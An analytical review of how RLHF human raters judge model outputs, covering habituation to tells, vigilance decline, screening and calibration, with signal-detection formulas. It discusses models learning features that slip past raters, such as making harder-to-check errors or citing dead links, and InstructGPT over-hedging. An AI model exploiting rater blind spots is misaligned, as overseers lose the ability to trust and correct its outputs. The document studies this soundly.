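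Russell and colleagues did not test any model trained on the experts' verdicts. Even the disguised articles came from a single prompt that listed clues. RLHF can go further because it also rewards features that get past raters, including ones nobody has described.

If experienced raters reliably mark down answers with invented links, the language model will learn to stop inventing links. It may become more truthful, or it may invent something harder to check, much as Wen and colleagues' model stopped writing fragile code but kept making other errors.

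A defender of the view can reply that raters also see the new version and can learn its tells. The Czech readers began to improve within a single session once they had feedback. Raters would learn faster still if they shared what they found. In the example of the exact statistic, one rater had to see about 800 answers to meet the tell often enough, but 30 raters who pooled their findings would need to see only about 27 each. Someone would still have to check which of those answers were wrong, and repeat the check each time the model changed.

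## The case that experienced raters get used to tells

Spotting a tell helps only if the rater keeps reacting to it. On the habituation view, a feature that stood out in the first week starts to look like a normal part of a good answer after several thousand outputs. If so, laboratory studies would understate how easily a model's outputs mislead professionals, because most participants in those studies are newcomers.

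Raters see enough outputs to get used to tells. One of Anthropic's busiest raters might look up the first oddly exact statistic they see, but by the six-hundredth they may expect a thorough answer to contain such numbers.

People do get used to some warnings. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of on-screen alerts about chatbot risks, cites earlier research in which computer users paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings. A suspicious statistic is like such a warning because it is often a false alarm and takes time to check.

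### A taste for familiar text

People tend to like things more once they have met them before, an effect known as mere exposure. They also tend to take text that is easy to read as truer and better. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that such habits lead raters to favor typical writing, which they call typicality bias. They treat the score that a rater's choices imply for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as a sum:

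$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's actual usefulness, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The middle term measures how typical the response is, using the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, assigns to it. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters reward typical wording even when it makes the response no more useful.

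Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from NVIDIA's HelpSteer ratings, using 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had scored as equally correct. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. The odds that raters found one response more helpful than the other rose by 42% to 47% for each standard deviation by which it was more typical.

This evidence comes from people rating language models, which is rare for the habituation mechanisms. But it doesn't show that the preference grows with experience, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare anyone's early and late ratings. Typicality here also means resemblance to writing in general, which raters had been reading all their lives.

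Another of their results suggests that raters can favor typical responses without long experience on the job. In the UltraFeedback dataset, the judgments came from GPT-4, which had not spent months getting used to a model's style. Base models assigned the higher probability to the response it preferred in 57.5% to 60.2% of pairs. In OpenAI's summarization data, where people made the judgments, the range was 51.6% to 56.4%. These figures don't control for quality, so part of the pattern may arise because better responses are also more typical.

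Training could strengthen raters' bias toward typical answers. Zhang and colleagues derive that RLHF raises the base model's probabilities to the power $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' bias and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. Suppose two answers are equally useful and the base model gives one of them three times as often as the other. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2, and the ratio becomes nine to one. Raters would then see even more of the typical answer in the next round, and if exposure increased their liking for it, $\alpha$ would rise too. The study supports the claim that raters' bias makes typical answers more common, but it did not test whether exposure increases the bias.

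### Words that people have learned to dislike

Familiarity can also turn people against a word. Juzek and Ward found that participants slightly preferred abstracts with more of the words that models overuse, but not when those words included "nuanced". Participants chose the abstract with more overused words 54.5% of the time in pairs without "nuanced", and 46.6% of the time when that abstract contained it. The researchers noticed this only afterwards and say it needs more data.

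Juzek and Ward had seen something similar in an earlier experiment, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), with 201 participants from India. Abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence did worse than versions without the overused words, while other abstracts with such words did about as well as the versions without them. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already knew "delve" as a mark of ChatGPT. Another possible reason is that the researchers had the model work several of these words into each abstract, which may have made the writing worse.

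Neither experiment involved experienced raters. But if people turned against "delve" because they had heard about it, how raters respond to a tell may depend on whether people talk about it. The raters in OpenAI's chat room could have kept each other alert to a known fault while getting used to one that nobody mentioned.

People can also stay irritated by a feature for a long time. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of antithesis in research papers they found annoying. One annotator marked a steady share as annoying after the first fifth of the items. The other's share was steady within each of two batches labeled on different days, but rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between them for items from 2026 papers. Neither became more tolerant, but their task reminded them to look for antithesis, and a rater judging whole answers has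 no such reminder.

### Attention that fades within a session

Vigilance decrement is a decline in attention during long periods of monitoring. The psychologist Mackworth demonstrated it long before language models existed, and similar declines occur in data labeling. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined a public dataset in which each annotator labeled 200 images in one sitting, and found 18 annotators whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half to the second. One improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered.

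The researchers were looking for people who got worse, because they wanted realistic examples for a simulation, so we can't tell from these 18 how common such a decline is. Some of them had probably just stopped trying. The decline in spotting fake news that Loth and colleagues observed is closer to a rater's task, but it too happened within a single session. A tired rater can recover overnight, so declining vigilance could explain a difference between newcomers and veterans only if some of the loss carried over from one day to the next.

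Boredom might carry over in this way, but OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT raters gives little evidence that they were bored. Of the 19 respondents, six agreed that the task was repetitive, none of them strongly, while seven disagreed and six were neutral. Eighteen found the work enjoyable and engaging. The survey was voluntary, however, and bored raters may have been less likely to answer it or may already have left.

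Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) followed people judging chatbot answers over three rounds. In *Plausibility as Failure*, they report that the evaluators relied more and more on surface cues and let well-written wrong answers pass. But the researchers deliberately changed the tasks and the rating forms in each round, and the tasks became denser, so the evaluators may have relied more on surface cues because the work got harder.

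### When errors become rare

People searching for something tend to miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. This finding comes from visual search, such as looking for weapons in scans of luggage, but there is a simple reason to expect it in rating too. Suppose a rater accepts or rejects single answers and knows one error tell, which appears in 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The model then improves, so that 5% of its answers are wrong instead of 40%. For every 100 answers:

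| | 40 answers wrong | 5 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the tell | 36, of which 24 are wrong | 22, of which 3 are wrong |
| Response to the tell that gives the fewest mistakes | Reject | Accept |
| Correct judgments overall | 72% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 100% |

The rater in the second column is as skilled as the one in the first, and the tell is as informative, but wrong answers are now so rare that most answers containing the tell are right. A rater who learns this from experience will accept answers despite the tell, making fewer mistakes overall but missing all five wrong answers. A newcomer who still expects the model to be unreliable will catch three of the five, but will also reject many good answers.

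Comparing two responses gives some protection, because if only one has the tell, the other is more likely to be better, however rare errors are. But a rater who seldom finds errors may stop looking for them.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who use AI at work said that repeated success had made further checking seem less worthwhile. One recalled that an AI citing an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. If raters respond the same way, their attention may recover whenever they catch an error. The most dangerous errors are those they never discover, because these give them no reason to check more.

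Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, looked for such a shift in programmers who reviewed code written by AI agents. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten proposed changes to public software projects during the first seven months of 2025. On average, reviewers approved 30.5% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second. About half became more approving, and 28% became less so. Among the 173 reviewers with at least 20 reviews, approval rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the latest.

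Like raters, these reviewers judged model outputs for months, and their approval rate rose. Yu and colleagues did not measure how much of the approved code was faulty, so it is unclear whether the reviewers became easier to fool. The coding agents may have improved during those seven months, or the reviewers may have learned which jobs to give them, and either would justify a higher approval rate.

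Their comments showed no sign of declining effort. They averaged 17.6 words in the earliest tenth and 17.5 in the latest, and stayed about as specific and as likely to ask for a change. But comments can't be used to detect reviewers who stop looking and approve without commenting.

### A standard that moves with the model

Raters judge a response partly against others they have seen, and in a company's pipeline most of those come from earlier versions of the same model. If every version has the same habit, a rater may come to expect it.

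Bai and colleagues at Anthropic saw a possible sign that raters' standards had changed. They scored models on an Elo scale, where the gap between two models' scores predicts how often people will prefer one's responses to the other's. In one test, models without RLHF scored closer together than in a similar earlier test. The researchers attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but added that raters' expectations might have shifted because they had recently been talking mostly to better models. Such a shift could narrow the gaps if people used to a good assistant find weak ones almost equally poor.

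Such a rater has become harder to please, the opposite of what the habituation view predicts. But the rater's standards could rise for some qualities and not others. After months of reading fluent responses, a rater might object to clumsy wording more quickly than a newcomer would and still be no more likely to check a date.

Anthropic's reward models were also worse at predicting raters' choices on later data. The final reward model was right on 74% of comparisons between responses from the earliest set of models, 70% from the next and 67% from the last. Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to better responses, since two good ones are harder to tell apart. But raters who had stopped paying attention would also have become less predictable, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

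The researchers guessed that the quality of their raters had probably improved over the project. They said this made it harder to judge whether repeated rounds of new ratings had improved the models, since better raters could account for some of the gain. The group of raters changed during that time, so the researchers may have meant that better raters joined, not that individual raters improved with practice.

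Bai and colleagues also thought that people who had done the task many times might have moved towards more esoteric conversations, because Anthropic discouraged repetition. New subjects could keep a rater alert, but could also make errors harder to recognize. A veteran might then accept more false answers than a newcomer without having become less attentive. Bai and colleagues measured none of these changes.

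In the last phase of the project, Anthropic replaced its models roughly once a week for about five weeks, so its raters had little time to get used to a fault found in only one version. Any features they did get used to would have had to persist across versions.

### OpenAI's check for labeler drift

The most direct evidence from a company's pipeline comes from OpenAI's summarization project. Stiennon and colleagues worried that raters' criteria might shift as new people joined and existing raters gained experience, so in most batches they included comparisons between human-written reference summaries and summaries by a baseline model trained only to imitate such references. A change in how often raters preferred the references would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the rate stayed relatively constant, within noise.

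This is evidence against a general change in taste. The baseline's summaries were also machine-written, so raters who had grown fonder of machine prose in general should have chosen them more often. But the baseline had never been trained against the raters' judgments. A model that had been might have learned to omit awkward details without raters noticing, and raters might have become even less likely to notice over time. If the baseline didn't do this, raters' choices between its summaries and the reference summaries would have stayed the same.

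OpenAI's counts of its training data show how the work moved away from what the check covered. The last column includes summaries from models trained with reinforcement learning and summaries the reward model had picked as the best of several attempts.

| Data added for | New comparisons | Baseline against reference | At least one summary optimized for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 10,790 | 5,404 (50%) | 0 |
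| Second | 31,124 | 14,203 (46%) | 4,192 (13%) |
| Third | 5,231 | 438 (8%) | 4,793 (92%) |
| Fourth | 17,564 | 1,439 (8%) | 15,074 (86%) |

By the end, raters spent most of their time on optimized summaries, but the check used unoptimized ones. The baseline also changed between stages, so later comparisons did not exactly repeat earlier ones.

The check could also have missed a considerable loss of attention. In OpenAI's main evaluation, people preferred summaries by a large model of the same type as the baseline to the references 43% of the time. If raters had started to choose at random in a fifth of such comparisons, that figure would have risen only to 44.4%. This 1.4-point rise is smaller than the margin of error, which is nearly five points either way with 438 comparisons and about two and a half with 1,439.

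Other public data can't easily fill the gap. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in widely used datasets. When people do, their answers vary a good deal. One annotator scored the same neutral reply to the question "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 one time and 54 another. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Since judgments vary this much over three days, an experienced rater who changes a judgment after six months has not necessarily got used to tells.

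### Crowdworkers over several months

If doing a task for a long time made people careless, the effect should show in other repetitive work. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analyzed about nine million image annotations that Amazon Mechanical Turk workers had made over periods of three to nine months. The busiest 1% of those writing image descriptions worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

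Their accuracy hardly changed. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks:

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing part of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about an image | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other workers' questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The last task is the closest to rating, and workers on it became slightly more accurate and about 25% faster. Hata and colleagues defined accuracy by the majority vote of other workers, which could hide errors that everyone had stopped noticing. But when they sent 15,000 items to three new workers six months later, the new majority agreed with the old one 99.3% of the time, so if the first group had got used to some kind of error, the new workers almost never noticed it either.

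Workers did form some habits. Their descriptions became a little more alike, and about 7% of writers fell back on stock phrases that would fit almost any picture. Most workers seem to have settled on a method early and kept to it, since their accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end of their time on the job to within 3.4 points on average.

An experiment with 1,134 other workers suggests that they were not simply doing the minimum. To have their work accepted, Hata and colleagues required some people to get at least 96% of the hidden test items right and others at least 70%. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, whether or not workers could see their score. Those who fell below the higher standard tended to leave, so a company that sets a high bar may end up with accurate veterans because less accurate workers have left.

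These results count against the idea that months of repetition make people inattentive. They count equally against the idea that practice alone makes people better judges, since workers got faster with experience but hardly more accurate. The results have less bearing on whether raters get used to a model's tells, because workers could see at a glance whether a zebra had stripes, and nobody was using their past mistakes to produce more convincing pictures.

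## The case that training teaches the guideline and not the truth

On the third view, companies select and train raters to agree with researchers. OpenAI and Meta tested candidates against their own teams' answers, and in OpenAI's summarization project the researchers kept correcting raters throughout their work. Raters who go through this should agree with researchers more and more often, but they won't necessarily catch more errors, because the researchers can be wrong about the same answers. If this view is right, laboratory studies are a fair guide to how easily professional raters are fooled, even though professionals get more training.

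### An entry test that a fooled rater can pass

Suppose a company screens candidates with 100 pairs of answers. In 20 of the pairs, the wrong answer is polished and the right one is plain. The other 80 are straightforward. A candidate who chooses the polished wrong answer all 20 times but gets everything else right scores 80%, which is enough to pass the 75% cutoff OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

The score also depends on the answer key. If the researchers who wrote the key were fooled by the same 20 answers as the candidate, the candidate scores 100%.

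| Candidate | Polished errors caught | Other pairs right | Score with a correct key | Score if the researchers were fooled too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always falls for polish | 0 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 80% | 100% |
| Makes no mistakes | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | 80% |
| Catches polished errors, careless elsewhere | 20 of 20 | 50 of 80 | 70% | 50% |

The faulty key marks polished wrong answers as better, so a candidate who caught every error would fail a pass mark as high as Meta's 87%. If the company hired this candidate anyway and used the same key for calibration, it would be teaching an accurate rater to prefer polished wrong answers.

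Researchers usually have more time than raters and can look things up, so they are unlikely to be fooled by all 20. But if they were fooled by half, the first two candidates would both score 90%, and the company could not tell them apart. The third view is therefore most plausible when researchers and raters make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes should be rare with summaries of Reddit posts, which anyone can compare with the original, and more common with questions that need expert knowledge.

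### Raters who skipped the test

InstructGPT offers a rough comparison between screened and unscreened raters. Ouyang and colleagues hired held-out raters from the same vendors, without giving them the screening test, to find out whether people outside the training team would also like the model. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (± 1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (± 1.5 points) for the screened raters who produced the training data.

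The gap is more than twice the combined margin, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison was not designed to test screening. The two groups may have judged different outputs, and people agree more often when one output is plainly better. The screened raters had also worked under two opposite orders of priority, which could have made them less consistent. Most of the screening dealt with sensitive content, so it may have done little to improve agreement on ordinary requests.

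The result is a problem for part of the third view. If entry tests make raters consistent, the screened raters should have agreed more than the unscreened ones. But the result also supports the view's claim that a high agreement rate is weak evidence of how well a company has prepared its raters. People who had never taken the test agreed at least as much, perhaps because they shared ordinary tastes or followed the same written instructions.

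Neither figure measures how often raters were right. If raters make mistakes independently, the formula used earlier for summaries implies that the held-out raters picked the better output about 87% of the time and the screened raters about 84%. But suppose that in 20 of every 100 pairs, every rater prefers a polished wrong answer, so they all agree. To reach the held-out raters' 77.3% agreement, they need to agree on only about 57 of the other 80 pairs, which would happen if each rater was right on 83% of those 80. Each rater would then be right on about 66 of the 100 pairs. An agreement rate of 77.3% is compatible with an accuracy of 87% or 66%, depending on how many mistakes the raters share.

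Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well a reward model predicts the choices of raters it was not trained on. They divided their raters into five groups, trained a reward model on four, and tested it on the fifth, leaving each group out once. The models predicted the choices of the left-out group 69.6% of the time (± 0.9), compared with 72.4% (± 0.4) for raters in the training groups. The second figure is about the rate at which raters agreed with one another.

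So the reward models had mostly learned what the raters had in common. All five groups had passed the same screening and read the same instructions, so the common element could have come from either, or from preferences that most people have. It could also have included common mistakes. A reward model that has learned to favor polished wrong answers will predict a new group's ratings well if those raters also favor such answers.

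### Anthropic's raters and dead links

Anthropic did not select its raters for agreement. When Bai and colleagues later checked about 320 comparisons, the raters agreed with researchers on only about 63% of them. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with OpenAI's two projects, but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

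The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, even though it learned only from the raters' choices. One would expect this if many of the disagreements came from individual lapses, which largely cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons. On a separate set of test items about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model chose the response the researchers considered better 86% of the time, while another research team had reported an average human score of 75% on the same items. The model therefore learned most of what the researchers wanted from the data, despite low agreement between individual raters and researchers.

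Averaging ratings can't remove a mistake that most raters make. If raters shared a preference for thorough answers, that could help explain why the reward model confidently ranked a misleading response above an admission of ignorance on three test items, although unfamiliar material may also have contributed.

Dead links are a clearer case of raters knowing a rule without applying it. Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. Raters still often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. Bai and colleagues describe these as probably among the simplest lies to debunk, since a rater only has to try the link.

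Bai and colleagues do not report how often raters chose such responses, or how often they would have done so without the instruction. The instruction probably had some effect, because the trained models became somewhat more honest and Bai and colleagues presume that it was the reason. Some raters may also have noticed that a link was dead and still thought the rest of the response was better. A quiz on the guideline would not have revealed the problem, because a rater could have answered every question about honesty correctly and still not opened any links while working.

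### High agreement on different standards

Agreement can also rise because people settle on private rules. In *Common Law Annotations* (2023), Lee, DeLucia and colleagues had six pairs of researchers develop guidelines for judging the same chatbot replies. Lee and colleagues compare the process to common law, in which courts in different countries develop different rules from their own precedents.

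Every pair started from the same one-sentence definitions of three qualities: how appropriate a reply was, how much information it contained, and how humanlike it was. The two members scored 50 replies separately on a five-point scale, met for half an hour to discuss their disagreements, and tried again. The target was an average of 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

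Two pairs rescored the same 50 replies in a new order until they reached the target, then moved on to a new set. Both succeeded, although their agreement fell when the new replies included cases they had not discussed. The other four pairs got new replies every time, and none reached the target. The high agreement may therefore have come partly from settling particular cases, which would carry over less to new ones.

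Agreement between members of different pairs was lower because the pairs had adopted different rules, as their recorded discussions show. To judge information content, one pair looked at how specific a reply was, while another looked at its length and whether its facts were correct. Some pairs judged humanlikeness from the reply alone, so a reply that repeated the user's words could score highly. Others also considered the conversation and gave such replies low scores. All of these rules are reasonable readings of the original definitions.

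After scoring a further 400 replies, the members of each pair drafted guidelines separately and merged their drafts. The researchers then gave the guidelines to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, keeping only those who had reached a kappa above 0.7 with the relevant pair on a trial task. On the main task, the workers agreed with each other much less:

| Guidelines the workers followed | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
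|---|---|---|---|
| Both used the first pair's | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both used the second pair's | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One used each of these | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same guideline, average for the other four pairs | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines, average for the other four pairs | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Workers usually agreed more when they had the same guideline, especially about humanlikeness, but some of the agreement figures were low. The trial had selected people who could match the researchers on a small set of replies, yet they were not consistent on a larger set. A company that reports only its entry-test scores could easily overestimate how closely its raters follow the guideline later.

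Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat agreement as a sign that ratings are valid. Their study supports this for qualities that people can define in several ways. It doesn't show that a group can agree on a falsehood, because nobody can look up the correct humanlikeness score. They cite a study that comes closer to showing this. In *SummEval* (2021), Fabbri and colleagues found that crowdworkers judging summaries agreed reasonably well with each other, and experts agreed well with each other, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated. At least one group must have consistently rated something other than what the researchers wanted.

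### What raters take from instructions

Instructions can themselves introduce errors. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined the instructions given to crowdworkers who wrote questions and similar items for 14 datasets used to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one simple word pattern, and the same pattern appeared in about 60% of the items workers then wrote.

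For one dataset about how long events last, every example in the instructions contained "how long", and so did 88% of the questions workers wrote, although people can ask about duration in many other ways. When the researchers collected new items for two datasets using instructions without examples, such patterns became much less common. Giving workers more examples did not reliably prevent the patterns. Five datasets had relatively many examples, yet the pattern was more frequent in the workers' items than in the instructions.

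These workers were writing items, and raters who judge answers might not copy examples in the same way, but the finding still suggests a plausible risk. Anthropic's guideline used an exact flight price as an example of a fact that a model could not know. A rater might conclude that exact prices are suspicious and fail to apply the lesson to an exact date or dosage.

Parmar and colleagues also found that such patterns can inflate test scores. Using a dataset of numerical questions, they trained a model only on items that followed the pattern in the instructions. It scored 75.7 on test items with the pattern and 31.8 on those without it. A company could overestimate its raters in the same way if one team wrote the guideline, the practice items and the test. Raters would do well on errors like those in the examples, but the company would learn little about how they handle other errors.

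InstructGPT may have learned to hedge too much from its raters' instructions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and weight. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges partly because they told raters to reward admitting uncertainty ("epistemic humility"). Raters may have rewarded hedged outputs, and the reward model learned to do the same.

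If they are right, the raters had learned the guideline but applied it to wording. Humility is a virtue when the answer is uncertain. A rater can spot a hedge without knowing anything about cannonballs and pumpkins, but needs some of that knowledge to see that this answer isn't uncertain. The raters probably weren't confused about the instructions, since all 19 who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do.

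A rater can follow a guideline perfectly without being able to judge the answer. OpenAI generally told its InstructGPT raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google asked contractors to rate the parts of a prompt they understood, and said that raters also gave useful feedback on style and format. A contractor who knows no chemistry could then accurately rate the layout of a chemistry answer. Unless the company keeps that rating separate from ratings of correctness, a wrong answer will benefit from being well formatted.

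### When training improves accuracy

Managers who rate their staff also have biases, and employers have studied this problem for decades. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, review several kinds of training, including rater error training, which teaches people about common mistakes such as being too lenient or letting a first impression influence the whole rating. This training reduces those mistakes, but some research has found that it can also make ratings less accurate. A manager who has heard that most raters are too lenient can comply by giving everyone lower marks, including the people who deserved high ones. Similarly, someone rating a model's answers who has heard that confident prose is appealing might mark down confident answers whether or not they are true.

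Frame-of-reference training has a better record. Trainees rate sample performances, see the scores that experts gave, and discuss the differences, much as OpenAI's summarization raters did during onboarding. Two reviews that combined earlier studies found accuracy gains of 0.50 and 0.83 standard deviations, which are moderate to large. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the third view, that training changes only consistency. But this research measures accuracy as closeness to experts' scores, so the gains bring raters closer to the truth only to the extent that the experts are right.

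Rosales Sánchez and colleagues compared several training programs in an experiment with 85 psychology students. The students watched a video of a fictional office worker over five working days, two of which the worker handled badly, and then rated the worker. They also watched a short film and marked which of 155 listed events had happened in it. They did this before the training, straight after it and a month later.

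Students who had studied rating errors knew more about them afterwards. But the students who had taken a program combining all the kinds of training came closest to the experts in rating the worker's main tasks. On the list of events, where the right answers did not depend on any expert's opinion, students improved each time they took the test, whatever training they had received. Practice may explain that improvement. The groups had only 15 to 19 students each, so the experiment could have missed modest effects, but it shows that people can learn the rules about errors without a matching gain in what they notice.

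Medical schools have had mixed results too. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of examiners who watch students perform clinical tasks. Some found modest gains in consistency or accuracy, while others found little change. Eighteen examiners in a 1980 study scored recorded examinations twice, two months apart. Some received up to two and a half hours of training in between, but it did not significantly improve their agreement.

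In another study, trained examiners gave lower marks than untrained ones. If training made raters of language models stricter in the same way, they would accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones, so their false positive rate would fall without any improvement in judgment. The benefits of calibration seemed clearest for borderline performances. Thampy and colleagues also point to research in which training had less influence on experienced workplace examiners, particularly when it conflicted with their own idea of competence. Long-serving raters of language models might similarly keep to an old standard after a company revises its guideline.

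Defenders of rater training can reply that a company need not train people only on its own preferences. It can name a known trick in the guideline and give feedback based on checked answers. Anthropic's experience with dead links suggests that naming a trick may not be enough when checking takes time. The evidence for feedback based on checked answers is stronger. In the experiment on consistently wrong advisors, seeing the correct answers protected people better than a general warning did. The Czech readers who learned after each pair which text a machine had written also improved.

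Feedback also made the Czech readers better judges of their own reliability. Milička and colleagues found that average confidence was almost the same with feedback (4.2 out of 7) as without it (4.3). But in the group without feedback, each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 13%, a pattern that was absent in the group with feedback. A company that gives more weight to confident judgments could therefore make its data worse if its raters have never found out when they are wrong.

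That experiment tested clues to a text's origin, for which the right answer is always known. To give raters the same kind of feedback about errors, a company would have to check many answers or plant errors itself, as OpenAI's contractors later did when they wrote deliberately misleading answers. Raters trained this way would learn to match the truth instead of the researchers' taste. But they might learn to spot only the kinds of error that people think to plant, while the errors that remain after RLHF are the kinds that raters have failed to notice.

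## How to tell learning from habituation in rating data

Each of the three views could be right about some raters, depending on their working conditions. The most important condition is probably the feedback raters get on their judgments. They seem most likely to learn the signs of an error if they hear which answers were wrong, to learn only the guideline if they hear what the researchers preferred, and to get used to the signs if they get no feedback.

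It also matters whether a tell correlates with errors. If it shows only where a response came from, a rater can get used to it without accepting more false answers.

The model may also change faster than raters learn. A rater who reads 400 answers a week would need two weeks to read the 800 in the earlier example about exact statistics, but Anthropic at one point replaced its models about once a week. When a tell disappears that quickly, raters have as much trouble learning it as getting used to it.

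### Sensitivity and leniency

A rater's false positive rate can rise because the rater has become worse at telling wrong answers from right ones, or because the rater has become more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each answer gives the rater some evidence that the answer is wrong, and that the rater rejects the answer if this evidence passes a threshold. Wrong answers usually give more evidence than right ones, but the amounts overlap.

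Let $H$ be the share of wrong outputs that a rater rejects, and $F$ the share of right outputs that the rater rejects. The usual formulas for the rater's sensitivity $d'$ and criterion $c$, as in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A rater who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often has a $d'$ of zero. A higher $c$ means the rater is more reluctant to reject anything. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs the rater accepts, is $1 - H$. In signal detection research, "false alarm" instead refers to $F$, the share of right outputs the rater rejects.

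Take the rater from the earlier example about rare errors, who rejected every answer with a certain tell. The tell appeared in 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, so $H$ was 0.60 and $F$ was 0.20. Here are three ways in which this rater might change:

| | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 40% |
| Less sensitive | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 55% |
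| More lenient | 0.45 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 0.68 | 55% |
| Overlooks the tell one time in four | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 55% |

The false positive rate rises by the same 15 points in both cases. The less sensitive rater rejects as many right answers as before but fewer wrong ones. The more lenient rater rejects fewer of both and is still just as good at telling them apart. The less sensitive rater's criterion also rises, because the formula measures it from the midpoint between the average right answer and the average wrong one, and that midpoint has moved.

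The last row, the simplest picture of habituation, lies between the other two. A rater who stops noticing a tell becomes somewhat less sensitive and also more lenient. A rise in $c$ with no fall in $d'$ would therefore be poor evidence of habituation, and would better fit a rater who has correctly noticed that errors are now rare. In baggage screening, where real threats are very rare, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* attributes the lower detection rate to this kind of shift in response tendency.

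Leniency matters much less when raters compare two answers, since they have to choose one of them anyway. On the same assumptions, a rater who sees one right and one wrong answer picks the right one with probability

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. This gives 78% for a $d'$ of 1.10, however lenient the rater is, and 69% for a $d'$ of 0.72. A company that knew which answer in each pair was right could therefore read its raters' sensitivity from ordinary comparisons.

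The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate $d'$ from accuracy. In Milička and colleagues' experiment, Czech readers chose correctly 65.1% of the time with feedback and 55.4% without it, which correspond to $d'$ values of about 0.55 and 0.19. Feedback made a large difference to sensitivity, and a change in leniency can't explain it because the readers always chose between one human and one machine text.

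### An example from mammograms

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer also decide whether to accept or question what they see, and hospitals eventually learn which women had the disease. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008), 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer.

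Among the 21 who read mammograms routinely, those over 45 missed 19% of the cancers and the younger ones missed 10%, but the older readers also recalled fewer healthy women for further tests, 32% compared with 42%. Their $d'$ is about 1.35, not far below the younger readers' 1.48, while their $c$ is −0.21 compared with −0.54. Much of the difference in misses arose because the older readers recalled women less readily. After adjusting for other factors, Molins and colleagues found no difference in overall accuracy by age.

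The comparison with the seven radiologists who rarely read mammograms gives the opposite result. They caught 84% of the cancers and the routine readers caught 85%, so regular practice seems to make almost no difference if we count only misses. But the occasional readers recalled 44% of healthy women, and the routine readers only 34%. So $d'$ was about 1.15 for the occasional readers and 1.45 for the routine ones. A study of language-model raters that reported only false positive rates could overestimate or underestimate how much they learned from experience.

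### When the usual formula fails

The formula for $d'$ assumes that the evidence varies as much among wrong outputs as among right ones. This may not hold for raters, because some wrong answers are absurd and others are right except for one date. It doesn't seem to hold for baggage screening. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019), 31 airport screeners inspected X-ray images both as usual and with instructions to reject bags more readily. Their $d'$ was lower when they rejected more, although their skill had not changed.

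Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating a second measure as well:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\big[z(H) - s\,z(F)\big]$$

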